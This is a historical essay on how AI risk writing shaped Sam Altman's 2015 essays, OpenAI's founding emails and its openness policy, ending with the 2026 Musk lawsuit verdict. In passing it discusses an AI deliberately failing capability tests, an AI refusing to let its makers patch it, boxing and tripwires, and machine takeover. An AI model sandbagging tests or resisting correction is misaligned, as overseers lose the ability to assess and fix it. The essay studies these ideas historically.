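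Altman then turns to evolution. If humans are no longer the fittest species, he writes, "we may go away", and in some sense that would be "the system working as designed". He adds that, as a human programmed to survive, he feels people should fight it. By Musk's account, Larry Page also thought of machines as the next stage of evolution, but saw no reason to fight it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar case in *Mind Children* (1988), welcoming intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Altman shares their view of what might happen but not their attitude to it. Nothing in the passage suggests that he drew on Bostrom, who asks what goals a machine would have and does not treat evolution as having a direction that people must accept or resist.

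### How progress might go vertical

Altman thinks progress in AI might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", so that things get out of control very quickly. He adds in brackets that it might also be so gradual that people barely notice. AI risk writers call the first possibility a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in 2010 that a hardware glut could make it faster still, because by the time anyone wrote the software there might be enough computers to run many copies of it at high speed. Altman also calls recursive self-improvement "a powerful force", but "recursive self-improvement" was a standard term by 2015, so his use of it doesn't show which source he took it from.

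Altman is less committed than his predecessors. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and Bostrom leaned towards a fast or moderate takeoff. Altman doesn't say which he expects, and he thinks it is hard to have strong opinions on whether SMI is ten or a hundred years away.

The mathematics he offers comes from elsewhere. He describes progress in machine intelligence as "a double exponential function", because human-written programs and computing power are improving exponentially and self-improving software will also improve itself exponentially. As he states it, the reasoning doesn't work. Two exponential improvements multiplied together give an ordinary exponential:

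$$e^{at}\cdot e^{bt}=e^{(a+b)t}$$

In a double exponential, the growth rate itself has to grow exponentially. That would happen if, for instance, the speed at which software improved itself were proportional to the computing power available, and computing power grew as $e^{at}$. If $I$ is the system's intelligence and $k$ a constant, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=k\,e^{at}\,I \quad\Rightarrow\quad I(t)=I_0\exp\!\left(\frac{k}{a}\left(e^{at}-1\right)\right)$$

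Altman may have had something like this in mind. Even so, the curve never becomes literally vertical, because it has a finite value at every date. Bostrom's takeoff equation can produce a vertical line. If the effort going into improvement rises in proportion to intelligence, and the difficulty falls in the same proportion, then $dI/dt=cI^2$ and the solution is

$$I(t)=\frac{I_0}{1-cI_0t}$$

which becomes infinite at $t=1/(cI_0)$. No real system could follow this all the way, but it shows that the two writers were working with different models.

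Kurzweil is a more likely source. In his essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001), he argued that the rate of exponential growth in computing was itself growing exponentially. His books were popular in Silicon Valley, so Altman could have picked up the idea there without reading him. Bostrom had deliberately avoided the association, writing on his first page that his book was not about "technological acceleration" or "exponential growth". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the shape of the curve as unsettled. It poses the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much further improvement a mind gets from improving itself, as a set of open questions, while Altman states an answer in one sentence.

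### Chimpanzees, cheap tricks and one algorithm

Altman observes that human brains "don't look all that different from chimp brains", yet have wildly different capabilities. Bostrom writes on the first page of his opening chapter that "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" led to a great leap in human cognitive ability. Yudkowsky (2006) uses chimpanzees to show that intelligence means more than book learning. He remarks that people like to contrast the clever professor with the successful chief executive, but that no chief executives are chimpanzees.

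Altman probably borrowed the comparison, though the evidence is weak because biologists had been discussing the small differences between humans and chimpanzees for decades. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use it to suggest that a small change in design can produce an enormous change in power. Altman also concludes that intelligence itself may be simple. He writes that people dismiss current AI as cheap tricks, but that human intelligence may be "just the emergent combination of a bunch of cheap tricks".

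Unlike Yudkowsky, Altman thinks human intelligence may emerge from a small number of algorithms running with a great deal of computing power. Yudkowsky had written that early researchers who expected a trained neural network to be intelligent were like alchemists, who mixed ingredients without knowing why the result should be gold. He and his colleagues also suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that would need new insight and would not "fall to Moore's Law", the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Altman noted that basic search with a lot of computing power had "just worked better than expected".

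Altman attributes the idea of a single algorithm to "many respected neocortex researchers" and to his undergraduate adviser, who had become excited about machine intelligence again because of brain research. In a short blog post about AI in February 2014, before Bostrom's book came out, he had credited a similar idea to Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. The idea came from machine learning and neuroscience, and it made SMI seem closer to him, since researchers might be "one algorithm away". He combined it with fears he had found in a different literature.

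In a footnote to part 2 on guessing when SMI might arrive, Altman tells the reader to assume 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, with the average neuron firing five times a second. He doesn't multiply the numbers, but they give about $5\times10^{14}$ synaptic events a second. In 1999 Kurzweil made the same kind of estimate with different assumptions and got $2\times10^{16}$ calculations a second, forty times as many. On the software side, Altman was impressed by programs that captioned photographs and by others that learned video games from the screen and the controls alone. He thought the weak point was unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data.

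He also complains that people redefine intelligence whenever a program does something well, as they had with chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. AI researchers had made that complaint for decades, and Bostrom quotes a version of it from John McCarthy, who gave the field its name. Altman says he prefers the phrase "machine intelligence" because "artificial" suggests something not real or not very good, but the phrase was already common. Bostrom used it throughout his book, and Muehlhauser's institute had put it in its name in 2013.

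### The Fermi paradox

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked why nobody has seen any other civilisations if the galaxy has room and time for so many. One of Altman's four favourite explanations is that biological intelligence always ends up creating machine intelligence, which wipes out biological life and then, "for some reason", decides to make itself undetectable.

He did not get this from Bostrom, whose account of superintelligence implies the opposite. In his discussion of resource acquisition, Bostrom argues that an unopposed superintelligence with almost any final goal would have a reason to send out self-reproducing probes. These would build a roughly spherical region of infrastructure, spreading from the home planet at some fraction of the speed of light for billions of years. Even a machine that cared only about its own planet could use the extra matter for defences,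 or for computers to plan better. If such a machine destroyed a civilisation, its infrastructure would therefore be much easier to see than the civilisation had been. Grace had made this objection on her blog in 2010, arguing that an AI that takes over everything within its reach can't explain why the sky looks empty.

Altman plainly noticed the difficulty, because he covers it with "for some reason". He has just said that most goals could make use of more resources. That should be as true of resources around the nearest stars as of those on Earth, so a machine that hides and stays at home gives up nearly everything it could have. It might hide because it fears other machines, and Bostrom concedes that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic complications that nobody yet understands. But this explanation works only if the machines of every civilisation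 hide and none makes a mistake. The background to the idea is more likely science fiction than philosophy. Fred Saberhagen began writing in 1963 about the Berserkers, machines that roam the galaxy destroying life.

### The first SMI and the default case

Two short phrases in part 2 are closer to Bostrom. The first is in Altman's case for regulation, which in an ideal world would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because "what happens with the first SMI to be developed will be very important". Altman does not say why the first should matter more than the second or the tenth, and the claim is not obvious, since the first aeroplane did not determine what later aeroplanes were like.

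Bostrom's reason is that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its goals would then determine what happens to everyone. Yudkowsky had called this a "first-mover effect" in his 2006 draft, and he and colleagues compared the first self-improving AI to the first molecule that could copy itself, which was crude but shaped all later life. Altman probably borrowed the conclusion without the argument. The part about good guys and bad guys is his own adaptation. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which he calls differential technological development, whereas Altman would treat good and bad developers differently.

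The second phrase comes near the end, where Altman writes that SMI could solve many of humanity's serious problems, "but in my opinion it is not the default case". In his eighth chapter, "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argues that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of creating a superintelligence, "absent a special effort". Programmers use the word "default" all the time, so Altman might not have taken it from Bostrom. But he uses it as Bostrom does, for what will happen unless somebody works to prevent it, and no other wording in part 2 is as close to Bostrom's. He is also more cautious than people who summarise the book as a prophecy of doom, since he denies that the good outcome is the default but doesn't say how likely the bad one is.

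The good outcomes he describes come from a more hopeful tradition. He writes that machine intelligence might help people upload themselves and "live forever in computers", or that SMI might in some way be a descendant of humanity. The most optimistic way of coexisting with it, in his view, would be "some version of 'the human/machine merge'". Altman puts the last phrase in quotation marks, as people do with an expression already in use. Moravec had written about uploading and machine descendants in the 1980s, and Kurzweil had centred his forecasts on people merging with machines.

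AI risk writers knew these ideas and mostly doubted that they would help in time. Bostrom discusses brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces as possible routes to superintelligence. Yudkowsky argued in his 2006 draft that engineers would almost certainly build an AI before anyone could scan a human brain and safely upgrade it. Altman avoids this objection by having the machine intelligence come first and work out how to upload people, but then somebody must already have made that intelligence safe. He remained interested in merging and published a blog post called "The Merge" in 2017.

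### Five proposals for regulation

Altman differed from the AI risk writers in calling for regulation at all. Yudkowsky and colleagues had responded to the computer scientist Bill Joy's suggestion to regulate and restrict such technologies worldwide by arguing that AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it gives would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. They preferred to work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with reliably benevolent motives. Musk's remark at MIT is the nearest precedent for the general idea of regulation, though it contained no plan.

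Altman proposed a set of rules in five parts but conceded that it was "not nearly specific enough". He wanted the rules to cover people who misuse machine intelligence, for example to disrupt financial markets or air traffic control, as well as what he called the "accident" case, in which SMI acts unpredictably. Bostrom is mostly concerned with the accident case.

**Watching progress.** Governments would look for groups anywhere in the world that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies working on SMI would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they did it. The search for hidden projects has a precedent in Bostrom's section on how states might monitor AI projects. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky had also mentioned a law requiring researchers to report publicly how they meant to keep their AIs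 friendly, but he thought such laws would be enough only if no single offender could cause a global catastrophe.

Regular demonstrations of capability to a government agency have no known precedent in AI risk writing. The closest thing is one of Bostrom's "tripwires", safety mechanisms that shut a system down or pause it at signs of danger. Bostrom suggests testing an AI's abilities frequently and pausing it if it improves unexpectedly fast, but the developers would do the testing themselves. He also warns that an AI that understood its position might deliberately fail the harder tests, a possibility Altman doesn't discuss.

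**Safeguards during development.** Altman suggests that, beyond a certain point, the law could require developers to work only on computers cut off from networks, to have a human approve each round of self-improvement, and to let outsiders review parts of the code. Isolation is the first method of control that Bostrom examines. He would also put the machine inside a metal mesh, in case it learned to send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its circuits. Engineers already used isolated computers and code review for ordinary security, so those measures are not specific to AI risk writing.

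Altman's doubts about the measures are better evidence of borrowing than the measures themselves. He is "not very optimistic" that they will work against anything except accidental errors, because people can be persuaded. Bostrom similarly regards confinement as a useful extra, never as the main protection. Altman seems to have added the idea of making such precautions compulsory.

The third proposal would require the first SMI to follow three operating rules. It must not cause "any direct or indirect harm to humanity", it should detect other SMIs under development but do nothing about them, and it should have no effect on the world apart from that detection.

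Altman calls the first rule "Asimov's zeroeth law". In Isaac Asimov's early robot stories, the First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. Asimov later added a law that overrode it and protected humanity as a whole, so a robot could harm one person to save the species. VentureBeat missed this distinction when it reported that Altman's SMI must not be able to "harm people".

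Altman could hardly have taken this rule from Bostrom, whose book he had recommended the week before. The book uses Asimov's laws as an example of how not to solve the problem. Bostrom asks how a robot should weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many, and whether stopping a sadist from hurting his victim counts as harming the sadist. If the robot must minimise the chance of any harm, the other laws never apply, because there is always some action that would change that chance by a microscopic amount. He suspects that Asimov wrote the laws so that they would fail in interesting ways and give him plots. Yudkowsky and colleagues also warned against giving an AI "a fixed set of imperatives that sounded like good ideas at the time".

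The third rule, on the other hand, resembles an approach that Bostrom took seriously. He calls it "domesticity", which means giving an AI the goal of limiting its own activities, for instance by answering questions accurately and otherwise having as little impact on the world as possible. He thought this might be easier to specify than a full set of human values, although somebody would still have to define "impact". Altman probably borrowed the idea, but he takes it to an extreme at which it stops making sense. An SMI that has no effect on the world can't harm humanity, which makes the first rule unnecessary, but it also can't cure a disease or answer a question.

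The rule about detection seems meant to deal with a problem Bostrom points out, that severely limiting one AI doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, because a different system will start it later. An SMI that watches for others would at least give a warning. Ben Goertzel had proposed a stronger version in 2012, an "AI nanny" that would watch the world and also stop people from building dangerous technology. There is no known precedent in the literature for an AI that watches but isn't allowed to intervene. Altman doesn't explain who would act on the warning, or how they could deal with a second SMI by themselves. He does say that nobody currently knows how to implement any of these rules.

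**Money for groups that comply.** Altman's fourth proposal was to fund research and development at groups that followed the rules, "especially for groups doing safety research". Nearly everyone in the field had been asking for safety funding, and Musk had pledged his $10 million only weeks earlier, but making the money conditional on obeying a regulator was new.

Altman's last proposal is a framework for working out a safe and happy future alongside SMI, with a merge of humans and machines as the most optimistic version. He adds that "we don't have to figure this out today". Bostrom had written several chapters on what people should want from a superintelligence and how to give it those aims, but Altman uses none of that material.

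The institutional details of Altman's proposal reflect his position as an investor in American start-ups. He thought regulation would need a new government agency because the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community", presumably through the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. To show that a government can restrict dangerous private knowledge, he cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that a private company developed and the US government classified. He expected the rules to work partly through finance, since most venture capital firms and large companies don't want to break major laws. A lone programmer in a garage would escape the rules, but he thought a well-funded group was more likely to succeed.

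Altman also answered the objection that regulation would only hand the lead to another country. He wrote that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the "huge head start and density of talent" of American companies. Yudkowsky and colleagues had worried about this kind of competition when they doubted that a treaty could hold. Altman's reply depends on the American lead being large. He wanted other governments to regulate SMI too, but his reply gives them no reason to do so.

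## The founding of OpenAI and the argument over openness

In March 2015 Altman was asking governments to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, but by May he wanted to build it. He wrote to Musk on 25 May that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start "a Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

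The exchange is public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the founders' messages from court filings and the company's own posts. Each side had reason to release messages that helped its case, some passages are redacted, and the founders also talked by phone. The emails are therefore good evidence of what the founders wrote and when, but an idea's absence from them is little evidence that the founders didn't discuss it.

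### A laboratory to get there first

Altman argued that AI was coming whatever anyone did, that it mattered who built it first, and that he and Musk should try to be first. He had already written in his second essay that the first SMI would be very important, a claim he probably took from Bostrom. The belief that nobody can stop AI is widespread. Bostrom calls his version the technological completion conjecture, but plenty of engineers who had never read him thought the same.

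Altman's conclusion differed from Bostrom's. Bostrom hoped that AI projects would collaborate, and he did not urge his readers to start another one. Altman's position was closer to Yudkowsky's early one. Yudkowsky's institute set out in 2000 to build an AI itself, and for years he hoped that a small, careful group would finish a friendly AI before somebody careless finished an unfriendly one. Nothing in the emails shows that Altman had this precedent in mind. The hostility to Google probably came from Musk's quarrel with Page rather than from any book.

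On 24 June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The group would try "to create the first general AI" and use it to give individuals more power, which he called the "distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant in unclear cases: Musk, Altman, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Researchers would get Y Combinator stock, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Altman also expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". He still wanted to publish a letter on regulation, but only once the laboratory was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

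This plan has a tension between sharing general AI and concentrating control over it. Whoever builds the first general AI will have the only one for a while, and Altman proposed to leave the hard decisions about it to a committee of five rich men. He presumably meant the group to build it first and then share the benefits. That would be one answer to Bostrom's worry about a decisive strategic advantage, but it depends entirely on the five men keeping their word.

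By November Altman had turned part of the safety requirement into a rule. On the 20th he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and that the researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk replied about the corporate structure and did not mention the rule.

An ordinary software start-up has no reason to plan for inventions that endanger humanity, so the rule shows the influence of AI risk writing as clearly as anything in the founding emails. Its exact source is harder to identify. One possible source is Bostrom's 2011 paper on "information hazards", the harms that true information can do. Another may have been the ethics board that DeepMind's founders insisted on when they sold their company to Google in 2014, since Musk followed DeepMind closely. Altman could also have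 thought of the rule himself.

### What the founders announced

The announcement OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December is much calmer than the emails. Brockman and Sutskever, who signed it, wrote that human-level AI might bring society enormous benefits, and might do equally enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". That phrase covers both accidents and misuse, as Altman's proposals for regulation had. Brockman and Sutskever did not mention extinction, superintelligence, Google or the board's power to stop a release. They promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

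Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts of the opening three days earlier. Musk wanted to spread AI as "an extension of all individual human wills", so that its power would not be too concentrated and would evolve "toward the future desired by the sum of humanity". The last phrase resembles Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", his 2004 proposal that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Bostrom explains the proposal at length in the book Musk had recommended. But Musk left out the conditions, which are the whole point of the proposal, so the resemblance may be accidental. Altman dropped Musk's phrase from his next draft, an hour later. The words about individual human wills and "the spirit of liberty" remained in the published text.

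In the announcement on OpenAI's site, the founders now say that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the press release on the Future of Life Institute's site the day it came out, and there the sentence ends "as is possible safely". The word "safely" would have been the only limit the founders placed on how widely they meant to distribute AI. A blogger who quoted the announcement six days later did not have the word either. Somebody may have cut it within the week, or two versions may have circulated from the start.

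### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger was Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose site, Slate Star Codex, was popular with AI risk writers. His 17 December post, *Should AI Be Open?*, begins in an imaginary 1920s in which a group of rich idealists fear that the first country to get an atomic bomb will rule the world. They discover a bomb that anyone can build without uranium, using parts from a Model T engine, although a mistake usually blows up the hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, they send the instructions to every household, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

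Musk and Altman had explained their strategy in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes. Levy asked what would happen if a Dr. Evil used OpenAI's work. Altman replied that most humans are good and keep the bad ones in check, and that "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought the real danger was a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else. Alexander objected that everyone in this conversation was talking about using a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". He wrote that if Dr. Evil could control one, that would already be better news than we have any right to expect.

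He replaced Dr. Evil with two other characters. Dr. Good tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, while Dr. Amoral only wants to finish first. Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral will win any fair race, and the hope had always been that the best researchers would join Dr. Good. But if Dr. Good publishes everything he discovers, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

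How much this matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. If AI improves slowly, many people will have AIs of about the same strength and can adjust them as they go, and Alexander agreed that OpenAI's model made most sense in that case. But he followed Bostrom in fearing a very fast, or "hard", takeoff. To make it plausible, he imagined a scale of animal intelligence on which cows score 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. Nearly all the differences that matter in practice fall in the last small interval, so an AI might cross it before anybody had time to react. There would then be no point in making sure everyone had an AI, because soon nobody would control them.

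He also thought the founders had skipped Bostrom's control problem. Google's best engineers had worked on Google Maps for years, and it still occasionally gave directions that led off a cliff. Google can patch its maps, but an AI more powerful than its makers might not let them patch it.

Alexander concluded that openness helps if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, but could be fatal if progress is fast and control is hard. He thought the harm in the second case was so much greater that he wanted a far stronger argument for openness than the founders had given. The weakest part of his post is its treatment of monopoly. He assumed that the government would break up an AI company that grew too powerful, and he was inclined not to worry about Google secretly taking over the world, asking whether Larry Page would be a worse ruler than the available politicians. Musk had helped start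 OpenAI largely because he believed Page would be worse.

Alexander ended by hoping that OpenAI's leaders had "a process for deciding which results not to share too quickly". Altman had proposed one in November, though Alexander could not have known that.

### Sutskever's reply

On 2 January 2016 Musk received an email with a link to Alexander's post. The sender wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that OpenAI's approach might increase the danger to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The court's copy hides his name, but Internal Tech Emails reproduces the message with its signature, "Demis". So Hassabis, whose warning in 2012 seems to have started Musk's worry about AI, also sent him the best-known criticism of OpenAI. Hassabis had a stake in the matter, since OpenAI had just been competing with him for staff.

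Musk forwarded the email within minutes, and Sutskever replied to him, Altman and Brockman in less than an hour. He fairly summarised the article's argument that if takeoff is very fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enormous amounts of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become "less open" as it approached its goal. The company's name, he wrote, meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was still right for the short and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

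This borrowing is documented and unusually complete. Alexander took the argument from Bostrom's book, which he cites, and it reached Sutskever through Hassabis and Musk. Sutskever restated it and drew a conclusion about policy. He also changed it slightly, replacing Alexander's Dr. Amoral, who is merely careless, with an unscrupulous villain closer to the Dr. Evil that Alexander had tried to get rid of.

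Alexander's article may not have changed anyone's mind. Altman had said in June 2015 that some work should perhaps stay closed, and in November he had planned for the board to block dangerous releases. Sutskever wrote as though he were explaining what "open" had meant all along. The article gave the founders a reason for secrecy that they accepted in writing, but they might have become more secretive even without it.

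In December 2015 Altman had made a simpler promise in public, telling Levy, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone." In March 2016 a fact-checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, and Brockman drafted a more qualified answer, which Musk approved. Brockman wrote that giving the research away was best for the world for now, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He said OpenAI would always give away the benefits. He still hoped that many agents of similar ability would keep any bad actor in check, but would not "claim we have all the answers".

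### Bostrom's paper and the Charter's sentence

Bostrom took up the same question in the technical report *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He mentions the "recently announced OpenAI initiative" and thanks all three founders of DeepMind for their comments, along with Paul Christiano and Miles Brundage, who both later worked at OpenAI. By August the debate was familiar enough that Krakovna (2016) listed the OpenAI announcement, Alexander's post and Bostrom's paper together in *Clopen AI*.

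In the version he published in *Global Policy* in 2017, Bostrom separates the control problem from what he calls the political problem, which is how to get the people who control an advanced AI to use it for the common good. He writes that openness might help with the political problem, because a small group would find it harder to keep the benefits to itself, and quotes Musk's remark to Levy that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible.

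Bostrom thought openness was mostly bad for the control problem because it would bring competitors closer together near the end of the race. Suppose a team needs six more months to build and test its safety mechanism after the rest of the AI is working. A team with a long lead has time to do this. If everybody has the same algorithms, a team that waits will lose to one that doesn't. The same applies to a safety mechanism that makes an AI run a hundred times slower. Alexander had made much the same argument with Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral, but Bostrom's version requires only a close race and one team willing to go ahead without safeguards, not a hard takeoff or a villain.

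He also answered the founders' hope that many AIs would restrain one another. He pointed out that competition among many humans did little to protect the other hominid species that once lived alongside them. And if laboratories copied each other's open code, their AIs might all have the same flaw.

Bostrom did not conclude that OpenAI should stop publishing. He thought anything it released in 2016 would probably have spread anyway by the time AI became dangerous, so a project could perhaps "start out open and then switch to a closed development policy" once the danger was near. Sutskever had described the same plan on 2 January 2016, so he can hardly have taken it from the paper. But Bostrom saw a problem that Sutskever had not mentioned. One of the main reasons for openness was to reassure everyone that no small group would monopolise advanced AI, and a group that can stop being open whenever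 it likes offers little reassurance. Bostrom wrote that reversible openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

On 2 April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter. In one sentence of the draft, OpenAI stated that it published most of its research at the time, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing" and that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. Musk replied, "Sounds fine", and the sentence went into the published Charter.

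The first half of the sentence restates Sutskever's email in formal language and omits the remark about recruitment. The second half is not in the email or in Alexander's post. Bostrom had recommended that mixture, treating openness about safety techniques as "unambiguously good" even where openness about code and algorithms was not. OpenAI probably took the idea from Bostrom, since Christiano had commented on his paper and was working at OpenAI by 2018. The word "security" may come from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report that OpenAI employees helped write, which asked researchers to rethink how openly they published work that criminals or hostile states could use.

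OpenAI later also had commercial reasons for its decisions about openness. Willison (2026) quotes an email of October 2022 in which Altman told the board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3, one of OpenAI's earlier language models, for people to run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". His reasons for openness here were competitive and didn't include the Charter's concerns about safety and security.

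### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

The founders feared who might control AGI at least as much as they feared AGI itself. In February 2016 Musk told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that if it won, its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" would be very bad news. He did not say what he based this description on. The phrase sounds like the inscription on Tolkien's ring, and the "one mind" could be a machine or Hassabis.

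The fear grew sharper in 2017, when it came to focus on Musk. That summer the founders agreed that they needed far more money than a nonprofit could raise and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI's post *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares and the position of chief executive. He told Sutskever in an email that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly, and he described a board of up to sixteen on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

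Sutskever and Brockman nearly agreed, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. The proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and although he had said he did not want that, he had shown in the negotiations how much control mattered to him. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

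The reasoning depends on an idea like Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, since a majority shareholder in an ordinary company has no dictatorial power outside it. Sutskever had used similar language in July, when he told Musk that with enough funding OpenAI would have a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The publisher's description of *Superintelligence* includes the question of whether people could "engineer initial conditions" that would make an intelligence explosion survivable. Scientists often use the phrase "initial conditions", but rarely about the creation of a machine that will decide the future. Sutskever probably got the idea from AI risk writing, though not necessarily from Bostrom.

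Bostrom did not think a single dominant power, which he called a singleton, was necessarily bad. A singleton need not be a tyranny, and he stresses in the openness paper that many human wills could shape its decisions. One could therefore want a singleton and still oppose "AGI dictatorship", which covers only the case where one person or a small group is in charge. Bostrom also worried about having no singleton at all. If some future weapon makes attack much easier than defence, someone in a world of many independent powers will sooner or later use it. In their interview with Levy, Musk and Altman had gone further than opposing dictatorship and preferred many AIs to few, which Bostrom thought might be dangerous in itself.

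In the letter, Sutskever and Brockman also assume that the dictator would be human. They worried about what Musk might do with an AGI that obeyed him, although Bostrom's book is mostly about machines that obey nobody. Alexander's 2015 complaint that the founders assumed somebody could use an AGI still applied.

### Conviction or recruitment

Critics of OpenAI have often suspected that its founders talked about danger to attract staff and donors, and several of the emails seem to support that suspicion. Musk wrote of the 2015 announcement, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." Brockman wanted the announcement's message to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". In January 2018 he told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground", and listed work on the "safety/control problem" among the things OpenAI must do to keep it.

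The founders recruited researchers by offering the freedom to publish and a laboratory that did not work for shareholders, not by talking about extinction. They left extinction out of the announcement, and mentioning it would have put off many AI researchers in 2015. Bostrom notes in his openness paper that talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because it builds their reputations. In his reply about Alexander's post, Sutskever gave recruitment as a reason for openness and the danger as his reason for ending it. Money also helped. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

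The suspicion is harder to dismiss when it comes to donors, because nearly all these emails were written to one, Elon Musk. Musk told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. He eventually gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman's email of May 2015 was private, but it was also a pitch to a potential donor who was known to fear AI and dislike Google, and it mentioned both. Brockman praised the moral high ground on a day when Musk was threatening to withdraw. Concern about risk also brought in other money. Holden Karnofsky's Open Philanthropy Project had granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that September Altman reported that Karnofsky might give more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

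The letter about dictatorship is better evidence of conviction. It offended Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, who stopped the negotiations at once and said he would no longer fund the project unless its writers firmly committed to staying. People who used the language of risk only to raise money would not have used it then. Musk's own messages also look sincere, since he was paying. In December 2018, after he had left the board, he was still writing that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis", according to the unredacted text in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.

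Altman is the hardest to judge. His 2015 essays predate the company, which counts in his favour, but Sutskever and Brockman, who knew him far better than any outsider did, asked him in the same letter, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

### Altman's credit to Yudkowsky

The emails in the archive don't mention Yudkowsky. But on 3 February 2023, more than seven years after OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and "was critical in the decision to start openai".

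By the definition used here, Altman's post documents a debt because it is testimony from someone involved. But he was not writing a history, and thanking Yudkowsky for speeding up AGI was also a way of teasing him. Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that AGI would probably kill everyone, and by then he regarded OpenAI as part of the problem. Altman followed the post by suggesting that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for what he had done. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post later that month, took it as a retort.

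The claim about DeepMind fits what is known. Hassabis and Legg had spoken at the Singularity Summit, and Peter Thiel, an early investor in their company, also gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. Altman may have meant that Yudkowsky was critical to OpenAI indirectly, because he helped DeepMind get started, Google bought it, and Musk and Altman started OpenAI so that Google would not be first. Altman may instead have meant that the founders had read Yudkowsky and believed him about what was at stake. He did not say which, so the post is evidence of Yudkowsky's influence on the decision to found the company, but not of any influence on the wording of its announcement or Charter.

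### What the verdict decided

Musk's suit made the meaning of these messages a legal question. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI used Sutskever's January 2016 reply to argue that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". Musk's "Yup" is strong evidence on that narrow point, because it shows what he accepted in private three weeks after the launch. It does not change what he and Altman had told the public.

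The trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for bringing his claims (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Gulf News, *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day. Musk called it a "terrible precedent" and said he would appeal (PBS, *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

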